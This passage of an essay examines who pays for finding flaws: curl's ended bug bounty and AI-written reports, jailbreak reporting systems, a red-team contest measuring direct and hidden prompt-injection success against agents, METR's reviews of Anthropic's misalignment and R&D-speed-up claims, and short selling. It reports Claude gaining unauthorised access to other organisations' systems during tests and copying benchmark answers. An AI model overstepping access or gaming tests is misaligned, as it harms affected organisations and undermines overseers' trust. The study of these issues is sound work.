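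The project started its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. An outside programme, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the awards, which ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). By the time the bounty ended, finders had reported 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and earned more than $100,000. The average was at least $1,150 per vulnerability, so most awards were probably near the bottom of the range.

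For years, more than 15% of the reports sent to curl described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5% as people began submitting AI-written reports that nobody had checked. One report in May 2025 described an attack on curl's HTTP/3 code and included output from a debugging tool, but the function it named did not exist and the output was fake. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said he wasted far too much time on it.

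A false report could take minutes to write, but the maintainers needed much longer to check it. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) describes how the curl project assesses reports. Its seven-person security team was getting three or four reports a week. Assessing each one usually involved several members and took anywhere from hours to days.

Stenberg first tried to discourage these reports without ending the bounty. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but people soon stopped answering it honestly. Banned users could open new accounts, and public ridicule helped only a little. He preferred ending the awards to charging a fee for each report, because international payments would be a burden and the fee could put off people with real findings.

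He suspected that people were sending false reports for the money, which makes sense because even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10,000 award is worth $10, probably more than it costs to generate and send a report. But HackerOne's figures suggest that money was only part of the explanation. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had no meaningful increase in reports over the same year. Perhaps curl attracted more reports because it was so well known.

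The project stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026 and moved its reporting channel from HackerOne to GitHub. GitHub's tools were a poor fit, and on 1 March the project returned to HackerOne without restoring the awards. Reports became much rarer in February, then came back in larger numbers than before, but this time they were mostly good (Stenberg 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). daily.dev's summary of that post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at about 15–16%.

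| Period | Awards | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | $500 to $10,000 | In 2024, roughly half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | $500 to $10,000 | Three or four a week by September | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | None | More than one a day | About 15–16% |

curl's experience doesn't establish whether ending the bounty drove away the people who sent false reports, because the awards, the reporting platform and the AI tools all changed within a few months. When somebody on social media asked Stenberg, who posts as bagder, what the project had changed, he answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". AI tools had become much better at finding real bugs and demonstrating them.

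It does show that a famous project can get plenty of good reports without paying for them. Searching had come to take so little effort that a little reputation, or publicity for a new tool, could satisfy the participation condition. A less famous project has less reputation to offer, so it might not get as many good reports without paying.

### When checking reports costs more than finding flaws

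Better reports did not reduce the workload of curl's maintainers. Suppose that each report takes four hours to assess, which is toward the low end of Stenberg's range. At 3.5 reports a week, the team would spend 14 hours a week on assessment. If 5% of the reports were real, that would be 80 hours for each confirmed vulnerability. If the team received seven reports a week and 15% were real, the time per confirmed vulnerability would fall to about 27 hours, but the total would double to 28 hours a week.

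The number of reports then rose again. In *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) describes receiving about ten a day over a weekend and the following days in October. If that rate continued, at four hours per report, assessing them would take 280 hours a week, enough to occupy all seven people full-time. The new reports may also take more than four hours each. In a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) noted that better reports take longer to assess.

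The talk included an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost $36 to check, roughly 400 times as much. Contrast Security sells security software, so it has an interest in this comparison, and not every finding needs to be checked by hand. But even if the true ratio were a tenth as large, whoever received the findings would still bear most of the cost.

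In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg argues that maintainers should not ignore the reports, because they are usually accurate and ignoring them would leave users with real vulnerabilities. False reports have almost disappeared since the spring, even though all of the hundreds of reports that curl received in recent months involved AI. The tools are still poor at distinguishing ordinary bugs from vulnerabilities, and their reports are far too long.

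In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email from Anthropic's free scanning service, which the project had asked to join. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Two weeks later, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and Stenberg was wondering whether to stay in the scheme if the findings remained so minor.

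Leaving would risk missing serious flaws, however. The same scanner had earlier found one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Stenberg rated it high severity and praised the report. He writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that it was one of 22 vulnerabilities due for repair in the October release. The maintainers can't know whether a report contains a serious flaw until they have assessed the report.

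Their main response has been to let more people help. Since 26 October, curl has asked finders to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, and that outsiders can now comment on these reports, suggest repairs and look for related mistakes. Attackers can read the reports too, which gives them slightly longer to exploit the flaws before users receive a repair. Stenberg accepts this risk because the maintainers can't keep up any other way.

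The curl project has also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. This saves work on minor problems, but a report of the same bug is now less likely to be accepted than it was last year, and would be less likely to earn an award if curl still paid them.

The curl project still offers no rewards, and bringing them back would do little for its current problem. The old bounty paid more than $100,000 to people who found flaws, but none of it went to the maintainers who checked the reports. People who fund a bounty don't necessarily fund the work it creates. Stenberg would like more of the companies that use curl to buy support contracts, so that the project could employ more developers. That would probably lead to more repairs now than spending the same amount on rewards.

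A large AI company can hire more people to check reports, but it can still have this problem. Google, for example, suspended vulnerability reports to its open-source programme in October. OpenAI tries to shift some of the work to finders and machines by paying more for reports with a reliable proof of concept and using its own models to reproduce flaws and test repairs. This should help establish whether a flaw exists. It may help less with judging whether a real bug could harm anybody, which takes up much of the curl maintainers' time.

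### One flaw in several companies' models

The same jailbreak can work on models from several companies. Developers rarely pass reports on to each other, so Longpre and colleagues often had to tell researchers who found such flaws to report them through several systems, each with its own form and rules.

Of the 12 systems in the survey, four accept reports only about the operator's own products, and the other eight accept reports about any company's products. Only three allow anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53.

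A longer form may prevent several rounds of questions later. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model's version, how the finder accessed it and where the finder was, because local laws differ. Many forms collect only the model's name.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool, to collect such details without a long form. It has only six required fields. Finders first state what kind of flaw they found, then see only the further questions that apply. They can download the finished report or send it in a standard, machine-readable format to several developers and public databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, helped the team develop the tool.

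This should make reporting easier, especially for a flaw that affects many models. But it doesn't pay the finder, and easier reporting could leave recipients with more reports to check. Better information should also make each report quicker to check, so their total work could rise or fall, but curl's experience suggests that the number of reports can grow very quickly.

Confidentiality rules can also prevent a warning from reaching other companies. Anthropic says it will never try to stop finders in its security bounty from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. But participants in its model safety programme must agree not to reveal a jailbreak to anyone outside the programme without its consent. A participant who found a universal jailbreak would apparently need Anthropic's permission before warning OpenAI or Google, even though universal jailbreaks are among the flaws most worth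 checking for in other companies' models.

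## Red-team contests and contracts: who pays and who controls the findings

A bug bounty usually pays only the first person to report a flaw. Gray Swan's 2025 red-teaming contest with the UK AI Security Institute also rewarded people for breaking models that many others had already broken. Such a contest is an expensive way to collect distinct flaws, but a good way to learn how easily models fail.

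### What the prize money bought

| | Number | Prize money for each |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 9.5 cents |
| Successful attempts | Over 62,000 | $2.77 |
| Attacks kept for the new benchmark | 4,700 | About $37 |
| Pairs of one model and one target behaviour | 968 | About $177 |
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | About $86 |

These figures come from dividing the $171,800 prize pool, so they leave out the cost of running the models, the platform and the judging. The contest also paid for a lot of repetition, since entrants broke each pairing of the 22 models and 44 target behaviours about 64 times on average. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the organisers applied a stricter automated judge and then kept at most five attacks per pair, so fewer than 8% of the successes went into the benchmark.

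The other attempts still helped measure how often attacks work. Attacks that entrants typed directly to an agent succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for attacks hidden in material the agent read while working. More capable models were not clearly harder to break. When the organisers replayed the collected attacks, a single try succeeded for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten tries succeeded for nearly all of them on most models.

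Because the contest covered models from eight developers, it could also show which weaknesses the models share. Attacks that worked on the most robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer often failed in similar ways. The collected attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the contest. Both were released within weeks of it, so their failures are evidence of shared weaknesses, not of developers ignoring the results.

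The average entrant made about 900 attempts. If each took a minute, the prizes averaged less than $6 an hour, and since half the money was for the leaders, most people earned much less. They probably took part for reasons other than money, such as practice, rank or the chance of a job.

### What prizes for the top ranks do to effort

Half of the prize pool, $86,000, was for the leading entrants. A simple model can show how such a prize affects effort. Suppose there is one prize of $R$, and that an entrant's chance of winning it equals their share of all the effort. Someone who puts in effort worth $x$, while the others together put in $Y$, can expect to gain

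$$\frac{Rx}{x+Y} - x$$

This is highest when $(x+Y)^2 = RY$. If all $n$ entrants are equally skilled and reason the same way, each puts in

$$x = \frac{R(n-1)}{n^2}$$

With an $86,000 prize, ten entrants would each put in effort worth $7,740, for a total of $77,400. If there were 2,000 entrants, each would put in about $43, for a total of just under $86,000. A larger crowd therefore gives the organisers more effort overall but very little from each entrant. This suits flaws that anyone might find in an hour, but it is a poor way to pay for a search that takes weeks.

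In this model, organisers would get the same effort if they divided the money in proportion to effort, because each entrant's average reward would be the same. Prizes for the top ranks matter because real entrants differ in skill. If the most skilled nearly always win, an ordinary entrant who sees the leaderboard after a few days has little reason to continue, but someone just below a paid rank has a strong one.

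The $45,000 split by number of successful breaks avoids this problem. It works out at about 73 cents per success, if all of them counted, and the hundredth success pays as much as the first. But it rewards people for repeating an easy attack. Neither kind of prize pays much to someone who spends the whole month on a single severe flaw in one model, since that person would finish with one break.

Entrants also had no say in what to test, because the organisers chose all 44 scenarios. After the contest, the developers could choose whether to repair anything.

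### What METR could see in October 2026

An evaluator under contract can see much more than a contest entrant, but the developer usually has more control over what the public learns. The important terms are how much the evaluator can see and for how long, who chooses the questions, what must stay secret, whether the evaluator can publish, and who hires the next evaluator. Two reviews about Anthropic that the research group METR published within three weeks of each other show how much these terms matter.

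Anthropic argued in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version of the report. They called their review relatively lightweight.

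METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and after seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

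Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and after hearing the company's comments, METR made only minor changes and left its conclusions unchanged. But when a company has such a veto, the public may never learn of the reviews it blocks, so published reviews may be more favorable to companies, on average, than all the reviews that evaluators wrote.

### More access and more redaction

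The terms changed that same month, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

It can still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster.

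| | Misalignment review, October | Research speed-up assessment, November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | A private version of the report and extensive other internal data |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Veto or redaction | Redaction of non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| What METR could tell readers about redactions | That there were none | That there were some, and whether its findings depended on them |

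The greater access did improve what the public learned. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In its internal report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was true but sounded more reassuring than Anthropic's own analysis.

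METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It would have had a weaker basis for saying so without access to the private report.

A review of a company's report also starts from questions that the company chose. Ajeya Cotra of METR considers this a serious limitation. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do. The November assessment was closer to this, since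 METR examined the speed-up itself as well as what Anthropic had written about it.

### Repeat clients and bad news

In October 2025, Anthropic published METR's independent review of Anthropic's first report on misalignment risk, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). METR reviewed a later report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and part of a broader risk report in May. Anthropic also joined Google, Meta and OpenAI in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. With the work in October and November, that makes seven published assessments in little more than a year.

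METR has published criticism of Anthropic's work, although an evaluator that wants more work from a company may have reason to avoid bad news about it. In its May review, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, which METR thought gave little information about the overall risk. METR also found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

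Such reviews can lead to quick corrections. In March, METR (2026) published its comments on two versions of the report on Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, and expected the public report to be updated in line with the second. The two versions were 20 days apart, whereas Scale AI took about eight months to repair SWE-Bench Pro after the first public warning. A company that has asked for a review is likely to accept its findings, so $a$ in the participation condition is high. But these corrections were to Anthropic's description of the risk, and rewriting a report is much easier than repairing a model.

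Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems before the reviewer has read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff gathering material for METR then came across transcripts that the scan had missed, and found a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. METR, with about 35 employees, could hardly have done a search of that size without the company's help.

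Still, in all three of the reviews above that assessed Anthropic's claims in detail (May, October and November), METR agreed with the company that the risk was low. It criticised the evidence and the reasoning. In May it said that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other information, including its own tests. An honest evaluator would reach these verdicts if the models were low-risk, but so might one that was willing to criticise a client's argument but reluctant to challenge its decisions. The harder test will come when METR thinks a model is too dangerous to use and the company disagrees.

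### When access depends on the last review

An evaluator that relies on a developer for access is much like Shleifer and Vishny's specialists, who lose funds just when prices are furthest from true value. The evaluator's findings are likely to be harshest when the developer's claims are furthest from the truth, which is also when the developer has most reason to cut off that access. An evaluator might hold back criticism to protect its access, as some specialists hold back cash early because they fear later withdrawals.

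Suppose an evaluator has a 90% chance of another contract after each mild review, so it can expect nine more reviews on average. If one harsh review lowers that chance to 60% for that round only, the average falls to six, so the evaluator loses three future reviews. If the usual chance is instead 50% and a harsh review lowers it to 20%, the average falls from 1 to 0.4, a loss of 0.6 reviews. The chance of renewal drops by 30 percentage points in both cases, but the evaluator in the closer relationship loses five times as many reviews. Longer and deeper access lets an evaluator find more, but it also gives the evaluator more to lose by publishing.

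The comparison with investors fails in two ways. First, investors withdraw because they can't tell bad luck from bad management, but they want their manager to be right. A developer can see that a critical review is correct and still prefer a gentler evaluator. Second, a good trader who loses one investor can look for another, but only Anthropic can give METR access to Anthropic's internal data. Losing one developer would matter less to an evaluator that worked with several, as METR did for its pilot exercise, but the evaluator would still lose its internal access to that developer's systems.

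So far, Anthropic has not behaved as this account would predict. METR criticised Anthropic's report in May, and Anthropic gave METR more access in October. Anthropic had promised in September to strengthen outside assessment, so dropping a well-known critic would have been embarrassing. That protection depends on publicity, and a less prominent evaluator might not be protected. If several firms compete for contracts and each developer chooses its own evaluator, the more lenient firms could win more work even if nobody asks for a favourable result.

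### Who pays the evaluators

METR does not take cash from AI companies for its work, but it accepts free use of their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that this use is worth millions of dollars and that METR is therefore not financially independent. Gyges also points to $10 million that METR received from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. The programme was funded by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic and whose former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic.

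Karnofsky was also one of four main authors on Anthropic's pilot report on misalignment risk, which METR reviewed in 2025. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges concludes that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, and that Anthropic could remove it at any time.

These ties are a good reason not to treat METR as a regulator, but they are weaker evidence that its findings are wrong, especially since it has published criticism of Anthropic's evidence several times. The worry about free model use also applies to almost anyone who tests commercial models at scale, because somebody has to pay for the computing. METR's greater weakness may be that it depends on the company for things money can't buy, such as internal documents and conversations with staff.

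The consulting firm Accenture is much larger than METR, but it has a direct commercial relationship with the company it will test. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture's evaluators would work inside Anthropic, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code.

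Anthropic's own criteria say that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Accenture could probably survive losing this contract, but it also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in customers trusting Claude. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem. According to Stanciuc, it says that pooled or government money would be better but neither is available yet.

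A developer could also buy a testing firm. The firm's staff might then see more than any outsider, but readers would have little reason to trust its findings more than the developer's own tests. Rival developers would probably also stop giving the firm access to their models.

### How much should stay secret

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing, is commercially sensitive. It would rather let a few evaluators see this information and publish reasoned conclusions.

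Every outside organisation that holds a developer's secrets gives attackers another place to look for them, and two incidents at METR support this concern about security. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

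Developers also need time to repair a flaw before attackers hear about it, and the contest's 30-day wait before publication gave them that time. A delay like that does the public little harm, because the information eventually comes out. METR's reviews in March and May met a similar need by giving Anthropic a chance to revise its reports. METR published its comments on both the original and the revised versions, so readers could see what the company had changed.

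Trade secrets are harder to handle because they may stay valuable for years. The more a new method speeds up AI research, the more it matters to a risk assessment and the more a competitor would want to know about it. A rule that protects commercially valuable information will therefore tend to remove the most important evidence, as it seems to have done in November.

Cotra argues for openness because outsiders should be able to judge the evidence for themselves. They would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing evidence would also make it easier to spot an evaluator who was too friendly to a client. It would help companies learn from each other too, because legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share such details privately.

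Cotra accepts that full openness is impractical. METR's own investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, included an appendix on its methods but left out its prompts and code.

The November assessment shows why access to the evidence matters even when an evaluator can publish its conclusions freely. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. A trusted evaluator's summary might have been enough if the evidence had pointed clearly one way. Here another competent reader could have reached a different conclusion, but the redactions hid the material from everyone outside the two organisations.

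## Betting against a score: short selling and prediction markets

A contracted evaluator sees only what the developer shows it, and a bug bounty hunter is paid only if the company accepts the report. Neither would need the company's approval if an investor paid for the finding instead. In 2016, the small security firm MedSec tried this by taking its findings to a short seller.

### The bet against St. Jude Medical

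MedSec had studied pacemakers and other heart devices made by the American company St. Jude Medical, and believed hackers could attack them through their wireless connections. It took its research to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that specialises in short selling. According to *St. Jude says report by short sellers 'false and misleading'*, Muddy Waters agreed to hire MedSec as a consultant, pay it a licensing fee for the research and give it a percentage of any profit.

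Muddy Waters published its accusations and announced its bet on the same day, 25 August 2016. It called for a recall and predicted that St. Jude could lose nearly half its revenue for two years. Star Tribune's *St. Jude stock tumbles as report questions company's cybersecurity* (2016) reports that the shares fell more than 8% within 90 minutes. They closed at $77.82, down 5%.

Suppose a short seller had borrowed 1,000 shares and sold them for $82 each, or $82,000 in total. The profit would depend on when the short seller bought the shares back to return to the lender. The figures below leave out borrowing fees.

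| When the short seller buys back | Price | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Close on 25 August | $77.82 | +$4,180 |
| Low point on 26 August | $75.34 | +$6,660 |
| Close on 6 September | $78.90 | +$3,100 |
| At Abbott's takeover price | $85.00 | −$3,000 |

The last row matters because Abbott Laboratories had agreed in April to buy St. Jude for $25 billion, or $85 a share. As long as investors expected the deal to go ahead, the share price was unlikely to fall far. Abbott completed the purchase, so a short seller who held on until then could have lost money even though MedSec had found a real flaw.

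MedSec never disclosed its earnings. If its share of the profit had been 20% and the price had fallen by 5%, Muddy Waters would have needed a short position of $17.2 million for MedSec to earn $172,000, the most that OpenAI now pays for a single flaw. Few people who find flaws have that much money, so they need a rich partner. They have to reveal the flaw to that partner, who could then make the trade without them, as the bank does in Kondo and Papanikolaou's model. Muddy Waters had a reason not to, because it needed MedSec's technical evidence to make the accusation believable.

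### What the regulator confirmed

St. Jude said that most of the claims concerned older versions of its home monitoring device without the latest security updates (Reuters, *St. Jude Calls Report of Cyber Flaw in Heart Monitors*, 2016). University of Michigan researchers produced the same error messages that MedSec had offered as proof, with no security flaw involved. They called the evidence inconclusive but did not say that the claims were false (Pressman, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*, 2016).

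On 7 September St. Jude sued both firms, accusing them of deliberately spreading false information to profit from a lower share price (Reuters' *Medical Supplier St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters*, 2016). The firms then hired a security consultancy, Bishop Fox, which supported their claims (SecurityWeek's *Muddy Waters, MedSec Respond to St. Jude Lawsuit*).

More independent support came on 9 January 2017, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed that the devices had vulnerabilities (Fornell, 2017, *FDA Confirms Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of St. Jude’s Implantable Cardiac Devices, Merlin Transmitter*). CISA's advisory, *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017), credits MedSec with finding one of them. The home transmitter and the company's website did not verify each other's identity, so an attacker could get between them. The advisory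 rated this flaw 8.9 out of 10 for severity. St. Jude had also confirmed the flaw and written an update to fix it.

A later recall to update software covered 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, though BioSpace's *FDA recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical pacemakers over hacking fears* mentions no known harm to patients. The lawsuit was still going in September 2017 (Medtech Insight's *Despite US FDA Alert, Abbott-Muddy Waters Lawsuit Continues*, 2017), and Abbott eventually settled it (Medtech Insight's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*).

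MedSec was right that the devices were vulnerable, but Muddy Waters may have exaggerated the danger. It said that even "low-level" hackers could work out an attack, but according to the advisory, exploiting the transmitter flaw would take a highly skilled one. A short seller has good reason to exaggerate, because the profit depends on how far the price falls in the first few days. The regulator did not confirm the vulnerability until four and a half months later.

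Under the participation condition, MedSec needed investors to believe its report but did not need St. Jude to accept it. This independence also led to a much higher legal cost, $L$, in the form of a lawsuit that lasted more than a year.

### The argument over publishing first

Security researchers usually tell the manufacturer about a flaw before they tell the public. St. Jude had an address for such reports and promised that an expert would reply within ten business days. MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, said the company had dismissed earlier warnings and that she had no confidence in approaching it directly. Peters (2016), in *MedSec/Muddy Waters & The Future Of IoT Security*, found no FDA warning letter to St. Jude about cybersecurity, but researchers may have warned the company privately.

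Even the regulator had little notice. A representative of the two firms estimated that they had emailed the FDA the day before publication, but the FDA said the report arrived on the morning of publication and was identical to the public version.

Peters quotes Marie Moe, a security researcher with a pacemaker, who accused the firms of using fear to increase their profit. Joshua Corman, who worked on medical device security, expected manufacturers to become less willing to cooperate with researchers. But Cesar Cerrudo of the security firm IOActive said that private reporting works less than half the time, and that a fall in the share price might make other companies more careful.

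MedSec withheld the technical details an attacker would need. This made publication safer but left outsiders unable to check the claims, which helps explain the Michigan team's doubts. A short seller wants to publish convincing proof as soon as possible, but proof of a flaw in a working device may amount to instructions for attacking it.

This objection is weaker for benchmark flaws. Publishing evidence that a test accepts wrong answers might help developers raise their scores, but it wouldn't endanger patients, as publishing a pacemaker flaw could. A universal jailbreak is closer to the St. Jude case because people could use it to cause serious harm.

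### Would it work against an AI company?

A finder can make money this way only if the company's shares are publicly traded, the flaw is serious enough to move the price, and the finder can quickly prove the flaw exists. Bone later added that the faulty product should be central to the company's business, since a flaw in a minor product would hardly affect a large company's shares.

Until recently, several of the best-known AI developers were private, though Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Amazon had been public for years. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 (TMTPost's *China's Top Two Large Model Firms Seeking Dual Listing*). SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion from its listing in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*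 (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially in June to go public but said it had not decided when to go ahead (Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

Short sellers have attacked several companies in the AI business, usually over their finances or sales:

| Company | Main accusation | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|
| SenseTime (2023) | Inflated revenue | Nearly 5% |
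| C3.ai | Aggressive accounting | 26% |
| AMD (2026) | Continued sales to China | 8% |
| Rezolve AI (2025) | Misleading claims about its AI and its revenue | Over 9% |

The figures come from Caixin's *Short-Seller Grizzly Accuses Chinese AI Software Firm SenseTime of Inflating Revenues* (2023), Reuters' *C3.ai tumbles 26% after letter from short seller*, Baystreet.ca's *Advanced Micro Devices Hit By Short Seller Report* and Asianet Newsable's *Rezolve AI stock tumbles on short seller accusations*.

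None of the four attacks was about a benchmark score, but the one on Rezolve came closest to an attack on AI performance. The short seller Fuzzy Panda alleged that the company's own language model was a "ChatGPT wrapper", according to *Rezolve AI faces short seller allegations of deceptive practices* (2025). Rezolve rejected Fuzzy Panda's report as misleading. The report also accused Rezolve of faking its revenue growth, so the fall in its share price doesn't show how much investors cared about the model.

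One reason may be that most benchmark flaws affect many developers at once. The broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro distorted every model's score, so a short seller would have had to work out which company would suffer most from a correction. Datacurve's finding that Claude had copied answers while two GPT models had not was more specific to one company. But Datacurve published it in May 2026, before Anthropic's shares were on the market, so nobody could short them.

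Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, but they are so volatile that the effect of an evaluation flaw on their price could be hard to see. They fell 13% on 24 November for no obvious reason, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). In June, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax lost about half their value in two weeks, according to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026).

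Suppose that news of a flaw lowers a share price by 2%, and that the price also moves at random with a standard deviation of 5% a day. A short seller who closes the bet after one day would lose money about 34% of the time. If investors took 20 trading days to accept the proof, the chance of a loss would rise to about 46%. Buying shares in a rival at the same time could offset swings that affect the whole industry, but not those that affect only one company.

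New listings can also be hard to short because early investors have promised not to sell for some months, which leaves fewer shares to borrow. A fund manager quoted by The Edge Singapore gave this as a reason why bearish opinions were slow to affect the share prices of companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax. Billions of Anthropic shares are under a similar restriction (MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026)). Anthropic shares can evidently still be borrowed, since *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears* reports that bets against the company have risen.

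Short selling therefore seems better suited to a dangerous flaw in a company's main AI product than to a faulty benchmark. Investors would probably react to proof that attackers could take over a popular agent, but this kind of flaw is also the most dangerous to publish before it is fixed.

### Betting on the ranking itself

Prediction markets avoid some of these problems because their contracts depend directly on a model's rank. Each contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Traders who distrust a model's score can bet against it without borrowing anything, by buying the opposite contract, which pays if the event doesn't happen.

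The best-known AI contracts ask which model or company is "best". On Polymarket, traders choose a company, and on Kalshi they choose a specific model. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) gives the results and trading volumes of both markets for 15 months, including these:

| Month | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Google | $36.3 million | $0.5 million |
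| February 2026 | Anthropic | $22.5 million | $3.2 million |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | $22.3 million | $0.06 million |
| October 2026 | Google | $4.2 million | $0.1 million |

Over the 15 months, trading volume was about $202 million on Polymarket and about $12 million on Kalshi. The two sites measure volume differently, and both figures are much larger than traders' profits because the same contract can be traded many times.

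"Best" here means first on the text leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, at a set time. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* pays out on the model with the highest Arena score at noon and breaks ties by the alphabetical order of the models' names. A company contract for December 2025, which Struct reproduces, would also have used alphabetical order, so Google would have won a tie with xAI.

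The contracts also pay out based on the ranking with "style control" off. Style control is Arena's adjustment for voters' known bias toward longer or more elaborately formatted answers. A trader who thinks the adjusted ranking is more accurate still has to bet on the unadjusted one.

These contracts have an equivalent of date 3 in Shleifer and Vishny's model, when everyone learns an asset's true value, but traders learn only the leaderboard score. If that score is inflated, a trader who bet on the AI model's real ability loses.

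### Why silence can pay better than reporting

Suppose a trader discovers that a flaw in the leaderboard has put Model X in first place. Other traders don't know this but think a rival might catch up, so a contract on X costs 80 cents and a contract against it costs 20 cents. The trader has $1,000 and is sure that X can lose its lead only through a correction.

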